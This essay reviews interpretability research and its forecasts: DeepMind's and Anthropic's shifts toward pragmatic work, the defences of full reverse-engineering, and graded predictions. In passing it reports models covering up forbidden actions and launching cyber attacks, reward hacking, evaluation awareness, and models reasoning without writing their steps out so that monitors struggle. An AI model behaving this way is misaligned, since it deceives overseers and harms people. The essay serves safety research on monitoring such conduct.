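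The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the pivot. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving its scores for how well SAEs reconstructed a model's activations, and that he didn't think he had learned much from it. The team learned more once it asked what it could do with an SAE, which led to comparisons in which ordinary probes outperformed SAEs.

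Better models were another reason, because researchers could now study behaviour such as evaluation awareness in real models, which had hardly been possible a year before. The team still does exploratory work, such as looking for anything strange in the transcripts from Gemini 3's training. It aims to stop exploring after two weeks and find an objective test of whether it has learned something true and useful.

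Nanda's main example was the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. He told the audience that the field's earlier aim of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here, and that subtracting the difference in activations between a pair of prompts had worked. He understated the earlier work's contribution, because ten of the 14 directions Anthropic subtracted were SAE features, and the methods for extracting them came from the effort to break models into readable parts.

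In a companion post, Google DeepMind set out revised theories of how interpretability could help, which it calls theories of change. They can be compared with Nanda's 2022 longlist:

| Theory in 2025 | Closest entries in 2022, with place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Science of misalignment: working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused | Better understanding of failures (14), evidence for or against threat models (4) |
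| Helping other areas of safety, for example by suppressing evaluation awareness or showing what a safety technique changed | Force-multiplier (1) |
| Preventing extremely harmful actions, for example with cheap probes that watch a model while it works | Auditing for deception (2), but during use instead of before release |
| Helping to align models directly, by using internals in training | Intervening on training (6), tools in the loss function (13) |

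Understanding failures has risen from near the bottom of the old ranking to the top of the new list. The new list has no counterpart to microscope AI or inspection between rivals. Its closest counterpart to norms and regulation is a remark that rigorous evidence would help people respond properly to a warning. "Training AIs to interpret other AIs" now appears as a plan to automate the research with AI agents.

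The team's largest change was to give up on the full audit. It now aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about why a model did one particular thing. In the terms of Hubinger's tech tree, the team now looks for one dangerous part of a model instead of trying to show that no part is dangerous. It considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it chose theories of impact that don't need completeness.

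The new theories also have problems, several of which Google DeepMind acknowledges. Companies would have to change their training systems substantially to use a model's internals in training, and would often do better by improving the data. Most interpretability methods study a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model makes thousands of passes, and one randomly chosen word can change the direction of its reasoning. The team also expects the field to move eventually to models that reason in numbers instead of words, which would make monitoring written reasoning unworkable.

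### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. It had focused mainly on a long-term effort to fully reverse-engineer models. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current projects include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying how models think and generalise at several levels of detail.

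Most of Lindsey's reasons are about demand for the work. Claude and other models had attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly, and the answers often depended on what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

Written reasoning was also becoming less useful for monitoring models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, Nanda had thought monitoring written reasoning was an easier option than interpretability, because a model working at the limit of its ability would probably need to write down its intermediate steps. The findings weaken this part of his case, since a model that needs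 to write less gives a monitor less to read.

Lindsey also concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to reach. Tools that translate activations into text have been more tractable, and they now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's assessment is unusually good evidence about Amodei's 2027 goal because it comes from the people responsible for meeting that goal and is unfavourable to them. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by the end of 2026, but a looser reading of the date leaves another year.

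Hubinger's later work also suggests a move away from cataloguing a model's features. He worked with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a whole activation without first dividing it into features. This doesn't mean he has withdrawn the tech tree, and its higher levels never specified a method.

Anthropic's management assesses the company's progress more broadly in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year. The report compares Anthropic's work with its charter and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help hold the company to its mission. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that it owes the public "an honest accounting". The assessment has five "pillars". The one on technical safety reads "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", which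 Anthropic takes to mean that people can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.

That goal is about outcomes, so the company could meet it without interpretability or miss it despite great progress in interpretability. It also has no date or threshold. It is a less useful test of the predictions about interpretability than the modest roadmap goal that Anthropic retired in October. The company also judges its own progress and has an obvious interest in the result.

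### The case for continuing with full reverse-engineering

Many researchers still pursue reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and names Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Leo Gao among them. It also lists Google DeepMind's December 2025 post among the critiques of the approach, so work evidently continued after that leading team's retreat.

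Gao, who led the OpenAI work that fitted an SAE to GPT-4, published a defence of the ambitious programme the same month. He argued that real understanding should carry over to situations nobody has tested, whereas a method tuned to problems in today's models may fail on later ones. He also argued that ambitious work does provide feedback, because researchers can look for ever smaller circuits and check that each one still does the job when they switch off the rest of the network.

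His example of progress was an OpenAI project that trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a Python program, the circuits were small enough to understand in full. But such models need much more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody would build a commercial one this way. A circuit can also pass the switching-off test without being the right explanation.

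A surprising defence came from Nick Cammarata, who changed his mind in the opposite direction from Nanda. He had worked with Olah on vision models and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. Only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He had accepted that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

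One piece of that evidence was a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example. He also retrained the vision model InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the improved version.

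Cammarata says most neurons that still seem to have several jobs grew the way a tree puts out branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, and that 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as "one thing", and says he kept a rough number only because early readers felt lost without one.

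In 2019, Olah forecast that models would become easier to interpret as they improved. The InceptionV1 result supports this forecast, since changes that helped the network learn also made it more readable. But Olah thought weak models would have muddled concepts because they lacked capacity, and Cammarata found that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

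If he is right, the prospects for a "yes" in Yudkowsky's market are mixed. Neurons for ideas that people recognise are easy to label, but those patterns would have been familiar in 2006.

Goodfire, which employs Cammarata and sells interpretability tools, has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to wait for outside replications, though many of the claims are about open models that anyone can examine. Alongside the ambitious programme, Goodfire also does the kind of applied work that DeepMind's team recommends. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating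 to earn its reward.

Other defenders object to how the pragmatists measure success. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that white-box tools must compete with black-box methods that don't have the same overhead, and that the projects that survive are those that beat the benchmark, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It also argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. The complaint about tracing is fair, but the language-switching case is a counterexample to the rest, since an NLA led researchers to a cause that they then confirmed in the training data.

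*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. Its examples include a 2013 visualisation method that helped two researchers build a record-setting image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for language models. These benefits are real, but they made AI more capable, which Segerie had counted against the field.

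*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatists that progress has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something. It proposes training an interpreter in which one network compresses activations into a short list of concepts and another uses that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. This design resembles an activation oracle with a readable intermediate step. The post promotes its own method, so it is not a neutral assessment of the dispute.

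### What a change of strategy is evidence of

A team may abandon a goal because it has become convinced the goal is out of reach, or because something else has become more urgent. Nanda gives mostly the first reason and Lindsey mostly the second, though each mentions both. A team may also change course because better tools for other purposes have appeared. NLAs didn't exist when Anthropic chose its original agenda, and a sensible team would have moved some people to them even if reverse-engineering had been going well.

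A team's change of strategy is weak evidence that reverse-engineering is failing. In an invented example, a team changes strategy 80 per cent of the time if reverse-engineering is failing, and 50 per cent of the time if it is on schedule but urgent safety work has come up. Seeing the change then multiplies the odds that reverse-engineering is failing by only 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). Changes by two independent teams would multiply them by 2.56. But Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's researchers read each other's work and had some of the same disappointments with SAEs, so the second team's change adds less evidence than the first.

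Measurements of how much the tools explain and the teams' own testimony both indicate that full reverse-engineering has fallen behind early hopes. The measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's priorities. Cammarata's work is a reason to think that the delay may be partly due to the tools, and that the goal is closer than the teams now assume.

Most of the predictions from 2022 and 2025 did not depend on full reverse-engineering. Nanda's discussion group ranked helping other researchers and auditing for deception highest, and both teams have moved towards that kind of work. Amodei's 2027 goal is to detect problems, so the change might even help achieve it. The change is worst for theories that need a complete account of a model, especially the full audit and the upper levels of Hubinger's tree.

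### Verdicts on forecasts and later judgements

- *Casper's predictions about Anthropic's 2024 SAE paper: met.* Everything he considered likely happened and nothing he considered unlikely did, by his own grading.
- *Yudkowsky's question about a useful and unfamiliar internal pattern: not yet due.* It closes at the end of December 2026, and the best-known candidates don't clearly qualify.
- *Olah's forecast that people could turn a neural network into readable code: not met.* Two leading teams have stopped making this their main aim, and the successes so far are on small networks or single tasks.
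- *Olah's forecast that models would become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level: partly met.* Better architectures made one vision model far more readable, and many neurons in large language models now seem readable too. Small models turned out to be less muddled than he expected.
- *Segerie's prediction that some other method would work better for most safety tasks: partly met.* Black-box methods won most of the comparisons in auditing and steering. Internals have done better at cheap monitoring and at finding a motive that a model's answers concealed.
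- *Segerie's prediction that the first AIs able to carry out a catastrophic plan would have to write out much of their reasoning: not yet due.* Both Anthropic and OpenAI report that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on, which is a bad sign for this forecast.
- *Segerie's prediction that insights from interpretability would be easier to use for capabilities than for oversight: too vague to score.* There are good examples of both uses, and no agreed way to compare how easy they were.
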